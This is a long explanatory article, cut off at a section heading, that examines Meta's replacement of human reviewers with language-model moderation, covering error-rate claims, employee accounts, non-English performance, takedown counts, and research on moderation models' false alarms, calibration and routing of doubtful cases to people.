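The model could have caught twice as many sexual solicitation violations as the review teams without judging any single post better, if it looked at many more posts than the reviewers, who only see what reaches their queue. If both judged the same posts, the teams must have missed at least half of the violations, which would be a strong argument for replacing them. It is also unclear how many mistakes the model avoids, since a 60% lower mistake rate might mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

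The 5,000 scam attempts a day are a modest number for a company of Meta's size. In 2025, Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads, or roughly 436,000 a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because scam ads and attempts to steal passwords are different problems, and a stolen account can do a lot of damage.

Meta's later comparison is broader and describes a smaller improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 900 posts correctly and 100 by mistake. A model that made 13% fewer of these mistakes and found 10% more violations would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

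Meta had already reduced mistakes by much more without replacing its reviewers. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimates that it cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by half between the end of 2024 and March 2025, and by more than 75% by August. SMEX, a digital-rights group, attributes part of the earlier drop to Meta looking for fewer violations. That is a fair point, and it makes the 13% look better, because a platform can easily make fewer mistakes by removing less, but the new systems are supposed to make fewer mistakes while catching more.

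It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The 13% and 10% appear in summaries of the Financial Times report from June, and Meta gave the Guardian the same numbers in November as the result of its "latest tests". Around June, Meta was telling staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark. If the figures came from tests of Gemini, they would not establish how well Muse Spark performs, though the two models may perform equally well.

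Better evidence for Meta comes from the live platforms. Precision on Instagram rose by roughly five percentage points between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026, while Facebook's barely changed. If the new systems had been removing harmless posts on a large scale that spring, these averages should have fallen. Over roughly the same months, views of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of all Facebook views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. Meta was due to start using AI tools to help measure this share in the same report, so a change in method could explain some of the fall.

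The absolute figures that Meta publishes worldwide are precision and prevalence, which reflect the combined work of people, older classifiers and language models. Meta's announcements and its global enforcement report omit the error rates of the language models and of the reviewers they replaced, the number of easy posts in the test sets, and a breakdown of the results by language. (Meta files separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act.) Meta must have both error rates, since it could not have calculated "13% fewer" without them.

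### A lower error rate can produce more errors

A system with a lower error rate than human reviewers can still make more errors in total if it makes more decisions. In a hypothetical example, reviewers make 1 million decisions and get 5% wrong, which is 50,000 errors. A language model's error rate is 13% lower, or 4.35%. But because the model is fast and cheap, the platform uses it for 2 million decisions, and it makes 87,000 errors.

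With 13% fewer errors per decision, the total number of errors returns to its old level once the number of decisions grows by about 15% (1 / 0.87 = 1.149). Growth on that scale is plausible because the size of the workforce used to limit how many cases Meta could review, and Meta promotes the new systems' ability to add capacity in any language as needed.

However, nobody reviewed the second million posts under the old arrangement, so any that broke the rules stayed up. If 5% did, the old total was 100,000 errors, and the model's 87,000 would be an improvement. If only 1% did, the old total was 60,000, and the model makes things worse. The totals are equal if 3.7% of the extra posts break the rules. This comparison treats a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad, and a platform or its users may well disagree.

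The same model can reduce mistakes when it reviews posts that users have reported, where violations are common, and increase them when it reviews every post on a platform. Meta's tests could show this if the company published separate results for each use.

Software faults can also affect many posts before anyone notices. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. In the following quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. Doubling the third-quarter rate would add over half a million mistakes a day. Meta did not say whether a language model was involved, and older software can fail in the same way.

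### What employees told the newspapers

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published interviews with anonymous Meta employees. They mainly complained that the AI systems misunderstand context and often remove posts that should stay up. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that they also said each failure reaches more users because software works so much faster than a person. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who considered human reviewers essential for nuanced decisions and expected mistakes without them.

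Meta responded by citing the 13% and 10% figures. It has also argued that language models handle satire and changing slang better than the older classifiers did. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the employees' criticism, which compared the models with people. Even if the models were better than people on average, they could still be worse at the nuanced cases these employees handle.

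It is also hard to know which mistakes come from language models, because Meta's moderation combines these models with older algorithms that filter and rank posts, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). One employee said that thousands of constantly changing variables make the reason for some decisions very difficult to find, even from inside the company.

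Employees also described "skeleton teams". Infobae reported that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, and one insider tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. In June, insiders had told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, with too little oversight and too few measures of performance. Meta rejected that criticism. In March it had said that it would strengthen its own specialist staff as it reduced its use of vendors, but the November statement that Harrison Dupré quotes covers accuracy and appeals, not staffing.

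The size of these teams matters because Meta's plan assigns the most complex decisions to people. If those people are leaving along with the contractors who handled routine cases, the difficult cases will either go to the models too or be delayed.

Finally, the employees said that when Meta makes a mistake, users now find it much harder to reach somebody who can reverse the decision, even if they know someone at the company. Meta replied that users can appeal. According to Axadle, a news outlet with its own complaints about Facebook's restrictions, the New York Times reported earlier in 2026 that Meta was relying more on AI both to suspend accounts and to process appeals. The newspaper's examples included Camille Hanson, an English teacher with nearly a million followers, whose accounts Meta permanently disabled for fraud and deception. Hanson denied wrongdoing, and Meta rejected the appeal.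 More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for greater transparency and human review of account appeals.

Meta's promise that people make the final decision on such appeals could still be true. It would cover a person who approves a model's recommendation after a few seconds as well as one who reads the account's history and the user's explanation. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended in June 2026 that people review the hard cases.

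Some employees would not rule out that political considerations influence how Meta designs or adjusts its algorithms, though they said this was hard to verify. Others thought AI had let the company draw attention away from controversial decisions about political posts. Meta said claims that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation or advocacy were baseless, and that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms.

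None of these employees gave an error rate, and the reports don't say how many of them the Guardian interviewed. People who deal with complaints see many failures but few of the millions of decisions that nobody disputes, so their impressions are weak evidence of how often the systems fail. Their accounts of empty teams and unanswered messages are better evidence because they saw these things directly. Meta's precision figures end in June 2026, five months before the interviews, so they can't rule out that matters got worse afterwards.

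### Languages other than English

Employees said the systems' trouble with context was worst outside English. Meta says the new systems can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, far beyond the roughly 80 languages it covered before, and can learn regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji.

The 98% is the share of people online whose languages the models cover, and it does not measure how well the models moderate in those languages. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) took it to mean 98% of the languages that people online speak. That would be a far larger claim, because a few dozen widely spoken languages account for most people online. The 98% also cannot be compared with the earlier 80, which is a number of languages.

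Meta's published average of 13% fewer mistakes could hide poor results in smaller languages. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of the test cases were in English and people made mistakes equally often in every language. A system that made 20% fewer mistakes than people in English and 15% more in the other languages would still make 13% fewer overall (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 13), but Facebook and Instagram users who write in Amharic or Burmese would be worse off.

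Models will probably do worse in such languages because they have less text to learn from, and a platform that employed few reviewers in a language will have few past decisions for training. It will also have few experts to decide the correct answers for its tests, so the tests will be least reliable in the languages where mistakes are most likely.

Language models could also improve moderation in small languages, where collecting the labelled examples that a classifier needs may never have been worth the cost. A language model can apply what it learned in one language to another. Aswad and colleagues accept that better moderation in languages with few resources is a possible benefit of Meta's plan. In a language where Meta previously had almost no moderation, even a mediocre model would probably catch more threats and scams. It would also remove more harmless posts, so some users could see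 the change as censorship even if others felt better protected.

There is little independent evidence on how well Meta's models perform outside English. The Oversight Board (2024) warned that poor understanding of a language and its context can cause both too much and too little enforcement, and argued that the benefits of generative AI should reach users beyond English-speaking countries and Western markets. In 2026 Aswad and colleagues added that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish test results for its models across cultures and conflict zones. These warnings come from people who have reviewed many of Meta's decisions, but they are not measurements of how the models perform.

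Meta could measure this without much difficulty. If fluent speakers re-judged 400 randomly chosen removals in a language, they could estimate precision to within about three percentage points. Doing this for a hundred languages would take 40,000 judgments, while Meta was making millions of removals every day in late 2024. Meta would have more trouble finding enough qualified speakers of the smallest languages, especially after cutting the vendors who employed them.

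### Repro Uncensored's count of takedowns

Critics most often cite figures from Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks digital censorship of groups concerned with gender, health and justice. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025, about 18 a month, and 657 in the first half of 2026, about 110 a month.

The second number may be too high. Infobae, citing Tech Times's description of the organisation's report, gives a total of 657 incidents across all platforms in 44 countries, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Arab48 attributes all 657 to Meta. Infobae's version is more detailed and probably correct, and it would put Meta's monthly figure at about 86, still nearly five times the average for 2025. The 210 "takedowns" included severe restrictions as well as removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

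Even a correct count would not give an error rate, because Repro Uncensored can't observe how many decisions Meta makes or how many of them are wrong. It learns about a case when somebody reports it or its researchers find it. Most people who lose an account have never heard of the organisation, so the number of wrongful takedowns could be many times higher. But some of the takedowns it records may not be wrongful. Supporters of Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, lost Instagram accounts in the days before the second round of the presidential election, and Meta said most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. If that is accurate, those removals are weak evidence about how well a language model interprets posts.

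The increase could also come partly from better reporting. In the autumn of 2025 Meta removed or restricted the accounts of more than 50 organisations, many of them abortion providers and queer groups in Europe and the UK, and campaigners publicised it widely. Groups that lost an account after that were more likely to know whom to tell. 7amleh's *Quarterly Report APRIL* (2026), which counts digital violations against Palestinian content, similarly cautions that a sharp fall in its June numbers may reflect changes in what users reported rather than a real decline in violations.

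The timing also makes it harder to blame the new models for the whole trend. Repro Uncensored counted 81 cases in 2024 and more than twice as many in 2025, when, by Meta's account, the company was still testing the advanced systems. Meta denied at the time any escalating trend of censorship. The larger jump in 2026 coincided with the rollout, but also with elections in several countries and more attention to the subject.

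A fivefold or sixfold increase is large enough to investigate, and individual cases can reveal problems that an average would hide. For example, if several clinics in different countries lost their accounts over the same kind of post about contraception, that would suggest the system misapplies a particular rule. Meta could then rerun those posts through the system to check.

Repro Uncensored also recorded 296 cases in which the user reported appealing, but only 98 have a documented reply from Meta. It is unclear how many of those replies came from a person. Some users may also have received a reply without telling the group.

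## Safety-Flag: which way moderation models err, and what their confidence is worth

Meta has not published separate error rates for the language models that moderate Facebook and Instagram, but outsiders can test models that anyone can download or rent. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 such models on about 1,400 items. It measured which kind of mistake each model tends to make, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its mistakes tend to occur where its confidence is lowest.

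The items are all in English and come from seven existing datasets, with about 200 from each, half harmful and half harmless. Some are statements about social groups or pieces of online conversation. Many are requests to a chatbot, including attempts to trick it and harmless requests that sound dangerous. One dataset describes actions that are morally right or wrong. So the test covers harmful text in general more than social media posts.

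Six of the models are general-purpose: Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. (The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters.) All six are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Four more are moderation models, trained to recognise harmful text. Hu added three models for reference: OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the Llama model with extra training in reasoning.

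Safety-Flag uses the datasets' own labels as the correct answers. To check them, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 independently label 150 items. Corrected for chance, agreement with the datasets' labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude, where 1 is perfect. On the 25 items from one dataset, Aegis, it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. The sample is small, but this suggests that some of the "mistakes" on Aegis are disputable.

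### Too many flags or too few

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items, including a sentence saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which it may have passed because the sentence contains no slur.

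Overall accuracy does not show which way a model errs. Gemma was right on 83% of the items and gpt-4.1-mini on 85%, but Gemma's false-alarm rate was almost five times as high, and gpt-4.1-mini missed more than three times as many harmful items.

Which way a model errs also depends on the material. Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless items from Aegis, but on BeaverTails, a set of questions to a chatbot with its answers, it missed more than it wrongly flagged. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items on BeaverTails but only 16% on XSTest, the set of requests that sound dangerous. A platform that picks a model from the averages could therefore get one that errs in the opposite direction on its own posts.

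The direction of error also isn't fixed within a model family. The reasoning version of Llama had a false-alarm rate of 16.5%, compared with 84.8% for the original, but a higher miss rate.

### What happens when A and B change places

Hu asked each model to answer A to flag an item or B to leave it alone. To test whether the letters mattered, Hu swapped them for four models on three datasets. In four of the 12 combinations, the main type of error reversed. On the dataset of moral judgments, OLMo originally missed 80% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Gemma's miss rate on the same dataset instead rose from 6% to 46%.

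Llama kept flagging too much, but its false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instruction while leaving the letters in place reduced it to 49%. The 85% average therefore describes Llama with one particular prompt, and a different prompt might have produced a much less striking number. The comparison between models is still fair in that they all had the same prompt, but they might not rank in the same order under another one.

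Earlier warnings about answer order in prompts thus apply to moderation too, at least for small models. The problem isn't universal, since Qwen2.5-7B kept its direction under both changes. A platform can check for it with little effort by running a sample of posts with both orders. If a verdict depends on which letter means "flag", the model's answer is unreliable and a person should probably decide.

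### Measuring confidence

Hu had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and also read it from their internal probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so Hu could directly compare the probabilities of A (flag) and B (don't flag). If A gets 90% and B gets 10%, the model flags the item with a confidence of 0.9.

To calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

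ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total, and the bars mean that the sign of the gap doesn't matter. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of those (80%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

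Judged by their internal probabilities, all six general models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama. The confidence scores the models stated were better calibrated in every case.

Overall ECE can hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items, where flagging nearly everything is correct, and 0.73 on harmless ones. OLMo's overall ECE of 0.127 was among the best, but it rose to 0.31 on harmful items, which OLMo often missed.

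Large models with the same ECE can also differ in calibration at high confidence. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 0.12 on a task about logical proofs, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12. A platform that automatically removes posts only above 95% confidence depends mostly on calibration in that range, so it should ask for calibration near its threshold as well as the ECE.

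### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct this kind of overconfidence fairly easily. It divides the log-odds of the verdict, z = ln(P(A) / P(B)), by a single number T, the temperature. The new probability of a flag is 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), so a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%.

Hu chose a temperature T for each model using half of the items, then tested it on the other half. Gemma's best T was about 6.2, which turns a raw confidence of 99.9% into 75%, and 90% into 59%. Its ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.037. Across the six general models, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6, although Llama's was still 0.118.

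Temperature scaling divides every z by the same positive number, so the sign of z, and therefore the verdict, stays the same. The order of the cases also stays the same, so scaling can't help a platform decide which cases are more doubtful than others. It does help the platform interpret its thresholds. Gemma's raw confidence must be about 99.999999% to reach 95% after scaling, so the town forum that removes posts at 0.95 would remove far more than it intended if it used the raw numbers.

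Half of Hu's items are harmful, but very few posts on a real platform are, which makes a flag less reliable there. If a model is perfectly calibrated on the balanced items, a post it flags at 95% has odds of 19 to 1 of being harmful. If only 1% of posts break the rules, those odds fall to 19 to 99, and the flag is right about 16% of the time. The real drop would probably be smaller, since most harmless posts on a platform are easier to classify than those in a test set and would rarely score 95%. A platform still has to calibrate on a sample of its own posts. Temperature scaling alone may not be enough, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged, whereas a change in prevalence shifts every score.

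### Giving the doubtful half to people

Confidence is most useful for moderation if it separates a model's mistakes from its correct verdicts. Hu tested this by sorting items by confidence and removing the least confident ones, as if a platform had sent them to reviewers. Coverage is the share of items the model still decides, and risk is its error rate on those items. Lowering coverage should lower risk if the mistakes are mostly among the low-confidence items.

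| Model | Risk at full coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Share of mistakes in the removed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With 1,000 items, Gemma makes 173 mistakes, of which 42 are in the half it keeps and 131 go to the reviewers. Choosing half the items at random would send the reviewers 50% of the mistakes, so OLMo's 62% is a modest improvement.

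OLMo does badly here despite its low ECE because ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 68% confidence to every item and was right 68% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which cases to send to reviewers. OLMo isn't that extreme, but it must give fairly high confidence to many of the harmful items it passes, or they would have gone to the reviewers.

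Part of OLMo's problem is that its confidence isn't comparable across types of content. When Hu removed the least confident half of each dataset separately, OLMo's risk fell to 19.3% instead of 24.7%. Treating the datasets separately made much less difference for Gemma. The equivalent on a platform would be a separate threshold for each queue, such as one for threats and one for insults.

The internal probabilities ranked mistakes better than the stated numbers for all six general models, even though the stated numbers were better calibrated. Hu also asked a model the same question five times and measured how often its answers agreed, but this method worked worst. Platforms that rent a model can't always use the internal probabilities, because some providers hide them, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini.

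Half of all posts is far more than any large platform could review. At 80% coverage, Gemma's risk was 12.6%, so sending a fifth of the items to people cut the error rate by a bit over a quarter. A platform could also train a separate model to choose which cases people see. These risk figures leave out the reviewers' own mistakes, which are not negligible on doubtful cases.

### Which model is cheapest depends on the posts

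A platform has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu combines the two rates in a formula for the average cost per post:

R = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × w × miss rate

Here p is prevalence, a false alarm costs 1, and a miss costs w.

| Moderation system | p = 0.5, w = 1 | p = 0.02, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.174 | 0.282 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.320 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.137 | 0.200 |
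| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Flagging nothing | 0.500 | 0.200 |

If half of the posts are harmful and both errors are equally bad, Gemma is much better than OLMo. If 2% are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error is 0.98 × 0.272 + 0.02 × 10 × 0.075 = 0.282 for Gemma and 0.98 × 0.098 + 0.02 × 10 × 0.541 = 0.204 for OLMo. OLMo is then better, although it misses more than half of the violations. With the same weighting, Gemma is better once more than about 3.6% of posts are harmful.

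I would not conclude that OLMo is a good moderator for such a platform, though.

Flagging nothing gives a loss of 0.200 in the same conditions, slightly lower than OLMo's and the same as Qwen2.5-32B's. In general, a model is worth running only if a miss does more harm than the false alarms the model raises for each violation it catches. At 2% prevalence, OLMo raises 10.5 false alarms per violation caught, and gpt-4.1-mini raises 3.7.

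These estimates are probably too pessimistic for real platforms, because they use false-alarm rates measured on harmless items that are often deliberately difficult. On the random Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gemini 3.5 raised about 0.8 false alarms per violation caught and GPT-5.6 about 2.2. At those rates, both models are worth running even if a miss is only a few times as bad as a false alarm.

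### Dedicated moderation models

Hu compared the dedicated models with the general ones on six of the datasets, leaving out the moral judgments because the dedicated models are not meant to make them.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
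| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis all had fewer false alarms and better calibration than the average for general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B inflates that average, but without it the false-alarm rate would still be about 23%. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also missed much more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it was likely to do poorly on a dataset like BeaverTails, which has 14. WildGuard and Aegis had low rates of both errors, but their training data overlaps with the datasets of the same names.

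The Bluesky study found the opposite pattern with newer models and real posts. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, none of which the human annotators considered harmful. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced this to 4.5%, compared with 2% for Llama 4, the general model it was built from. Shieldstral, a dedicated moderation model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of random posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct.

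One likely reason is that makers train many of these models to screen chatbot conversations, and most of Hu's datasets resemble those conversations more than Bluesky does. The general models in the Bluesky study were also much stronger than Hu's. A platform choosing a moderation model today should probably give more weight to the Bluesky results.

### The same sentence, seven scores

Hu's models disagree partly because some are better than others. Commercial systems disagree too, as Fasching and Lelkes (2025) showed in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They had seven systems score more than 1.3 million artificial sentences for hate speech on a scale from 0 to 1. They built most of the sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to act on it. This let them compare scores for sentences that were identical except for the group.

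The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's. Across the systems, attacks on people for their sexual orientation or race scored higher than the same attacks on people for their education or interests.

The systems' scores differ more than their decisions do, because each system has its own scale. OpenAI's service seemed to flag sentences from a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63, so both would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on OpenAI's and 0.7 on Mistral's.

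The friendly sentences in the test are more informative. Mistral's service scored positive statements about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave at most 0.142. These scores amount to different policies on whether a slur breaks the rules regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

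Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so their test measures what each system does by default. A written policy should narrow the gap. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 received the full policy in the Bluesky study, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had moderated and higher on the others. The systems from 2025 are also old now, and templates lack the context and slang of real posts. But a platform that relies on a provider's default settings adopts that provider's view of what counts as hate speech.

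### Stronger models

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their confidence isn't automatically more reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that calibration was generally better in larger models and with longer reasoning. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, had the worst calibration in the study. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 answered questions with about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Almost all of GPT-5.6's answers had a confidence above 90%, so a platform would have little basis for using confidence to separate reliable answers from doubtful ones.

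A strong model's confidence estimates can be informative even when the numbers are inaccurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open mathematical problems before trying them. In pairs of one problem it solved and one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

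Those tests did not cover moderation, where people dispute many of the right answers. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read rules in plain language but return a choice and a probability instead of text. Jev's confidence helped select cases for review in several settings, although it was not consistently calibrated. Laya's was less useful for finding mistakes. Hu found the same separation between calibration and ranking.

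Models face the hardest conditions when they moderate a whole platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in 2022, and found that 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of these only by flagging many more harmless tweets. The older classifiers were no better at deciding which tweets were hateful, mostly because they confused offensive tweets with hateful ones, but they ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest.

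In a million tweets, reviewers would read 32,000 and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or roughly one in every 22. Tonneau and colleagues propose that people review the highest-scoring tweets, starting with those spreading fastest, and that software remove nothing by itself. In Hu's test, people review the least confident verdicts and the model decides the rest. When violations are this rare, the first approach is safer for users who have done nothing wrong, but it needs enough reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate speech would have cost Twitter about 1.3% of its annual revenue.

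## Zefr's experiment in choosing which cases a person sees

A platform that lets a language model decide most cases still has to choose which ones to send to people. Hu's test sorted verdicts by a single measure of confidence. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (first released in January 2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to combine several warning signs and predict when the moderating model is wrong. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that classifies online videos for advertisers who want to keep their ads away from certain material. Their method clearly improved error prediction on text for most models, but less reliably on video. The savings they report are much too large because their cost formula counts each caught error twice.

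### A second model that predicts mistakes

The moderating model takes a definition and a text or video, and outputs a number: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for "not enough evidence" or 3 for "policy unclear". The researchers use the model's token probabilities to calculate the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and how widely the probability is spread across the options. The model also outputs its own confidence rating from 0 to 100.

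The second model is a ridge regression. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the verdict is right. It learns the weights from cases where the researchers know the correct answer. Many signals overlap (a model with a high top probability also has a large gap), and ridge regression handles this by keeping the weights small. The system accepts the verdict if the probability of a correct verdict is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person for review.

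The token probabilities were the most useful signals for most of the moderating models. Stated confidence also helped, though it is a poor guide on its own.

Bachar and colleagues also had the models write out three steps of reasoning before answering. This raised the models' confidence and worsened their calibration, so the researchers left it out of their reported results and give no figures for the effect. ConfidenceBench generally found the opposite, but it tested newer models, many of them trained to reason, whereas the Zefr study mostly prompted small or older models to reason. One possible explanation is that once a model has written an argument for "yes", it is almost certain to answer "yes", however weak the argument.

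### "Not enough evidence" and "policy unclear"

A platform can see from a low confidence score that a verdict is doubtful, but not why. The two special answers are meant to give the reason.

"Not enough evidence" means that the model can interpret the rule but can't determine what the post shows, perhaps because a transcript is missing or a video frame is ambiguous. The post about rats in the town square is an example because its photo shows both bins and tents. Bachar and colleagues would send it to a senior reviewer, which will help only if the reviewer can find information the model didn't have, such as an earlier post or local knowledge.

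"Policy unclear" means that the model can identify what the post shows, but the rule doesn't settle whether the post breaks it. Suppose someone on the town forum calls the asylum seekers a virus. Rule 4.2 forbids comparing people to animals, and a virus isn't an animal. More context won't resolve this. A reviewer could rule on the post, but the next reviewer might rule the other way, so whoever writes the policy needs to decide whether 4.2 covers viruses. The forum can then apply that decision to every similar post.

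When a model gave one of the special answers, the researchers asked again and allowed only yes or no, to see whether the model would have been right if forced to choose. The second model still used the original answer as a signal. That signal improved the results, most visibly for two of Google's small Gemini models, although the special answers were rare (under 5% of the video cases).

That is evidence that the special answers help predict mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model picks the right one of the two, and models' explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable. A platform could easily test this by having policy staff read a sample of the "policy unclear" cases and count how many involve a real gap in the rules.

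### Better on text, mixed on video

The text test used 1,680 English texts from OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A text can have several labels, and the researchers counted each pairing of a text and a label as a separate case. The final test used about 900 of these cases.

The videos came from an earlier Zefr study, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,500 videos in 12 languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. It collected 500 for each of three topics: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Many videos break no platform's rules. A children's story, for example, counts as a "risk" here only because an advertiser such as a brewery doesn't want its ads beside it. The final test used about 300 videos.

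The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The "simple" columns show the best of three measures based on token probabilities alone.

| Moderating model | Text, simple | Text, second model | Video, simple | Video, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 83.6% | 93.5% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| gpt-4o | 90.5% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
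| gpt-4.1-mini | 91.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 85.7% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.8% | 86.3% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 92.1% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 70.8% | 70.7% |

On text, the second model improved the ranking for every moderating model, but the gain was large mainly where the simple measures had been weak, and almost nothing for gpt-4o. On video, it improved the ranking for three of the nine models, made little difference for five and made the ranking clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

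Each video test contained only 45 errors, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The second model also had about 800 video examples to learn from, compared with 3,500 for text, and the videos varied much more in language and format. More training data might help, but a platform would need to produce it for each moderating model it uses, since the warning signs that work for gpt-4o-mini may not work for Gemini.

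### When a review is worth its cost

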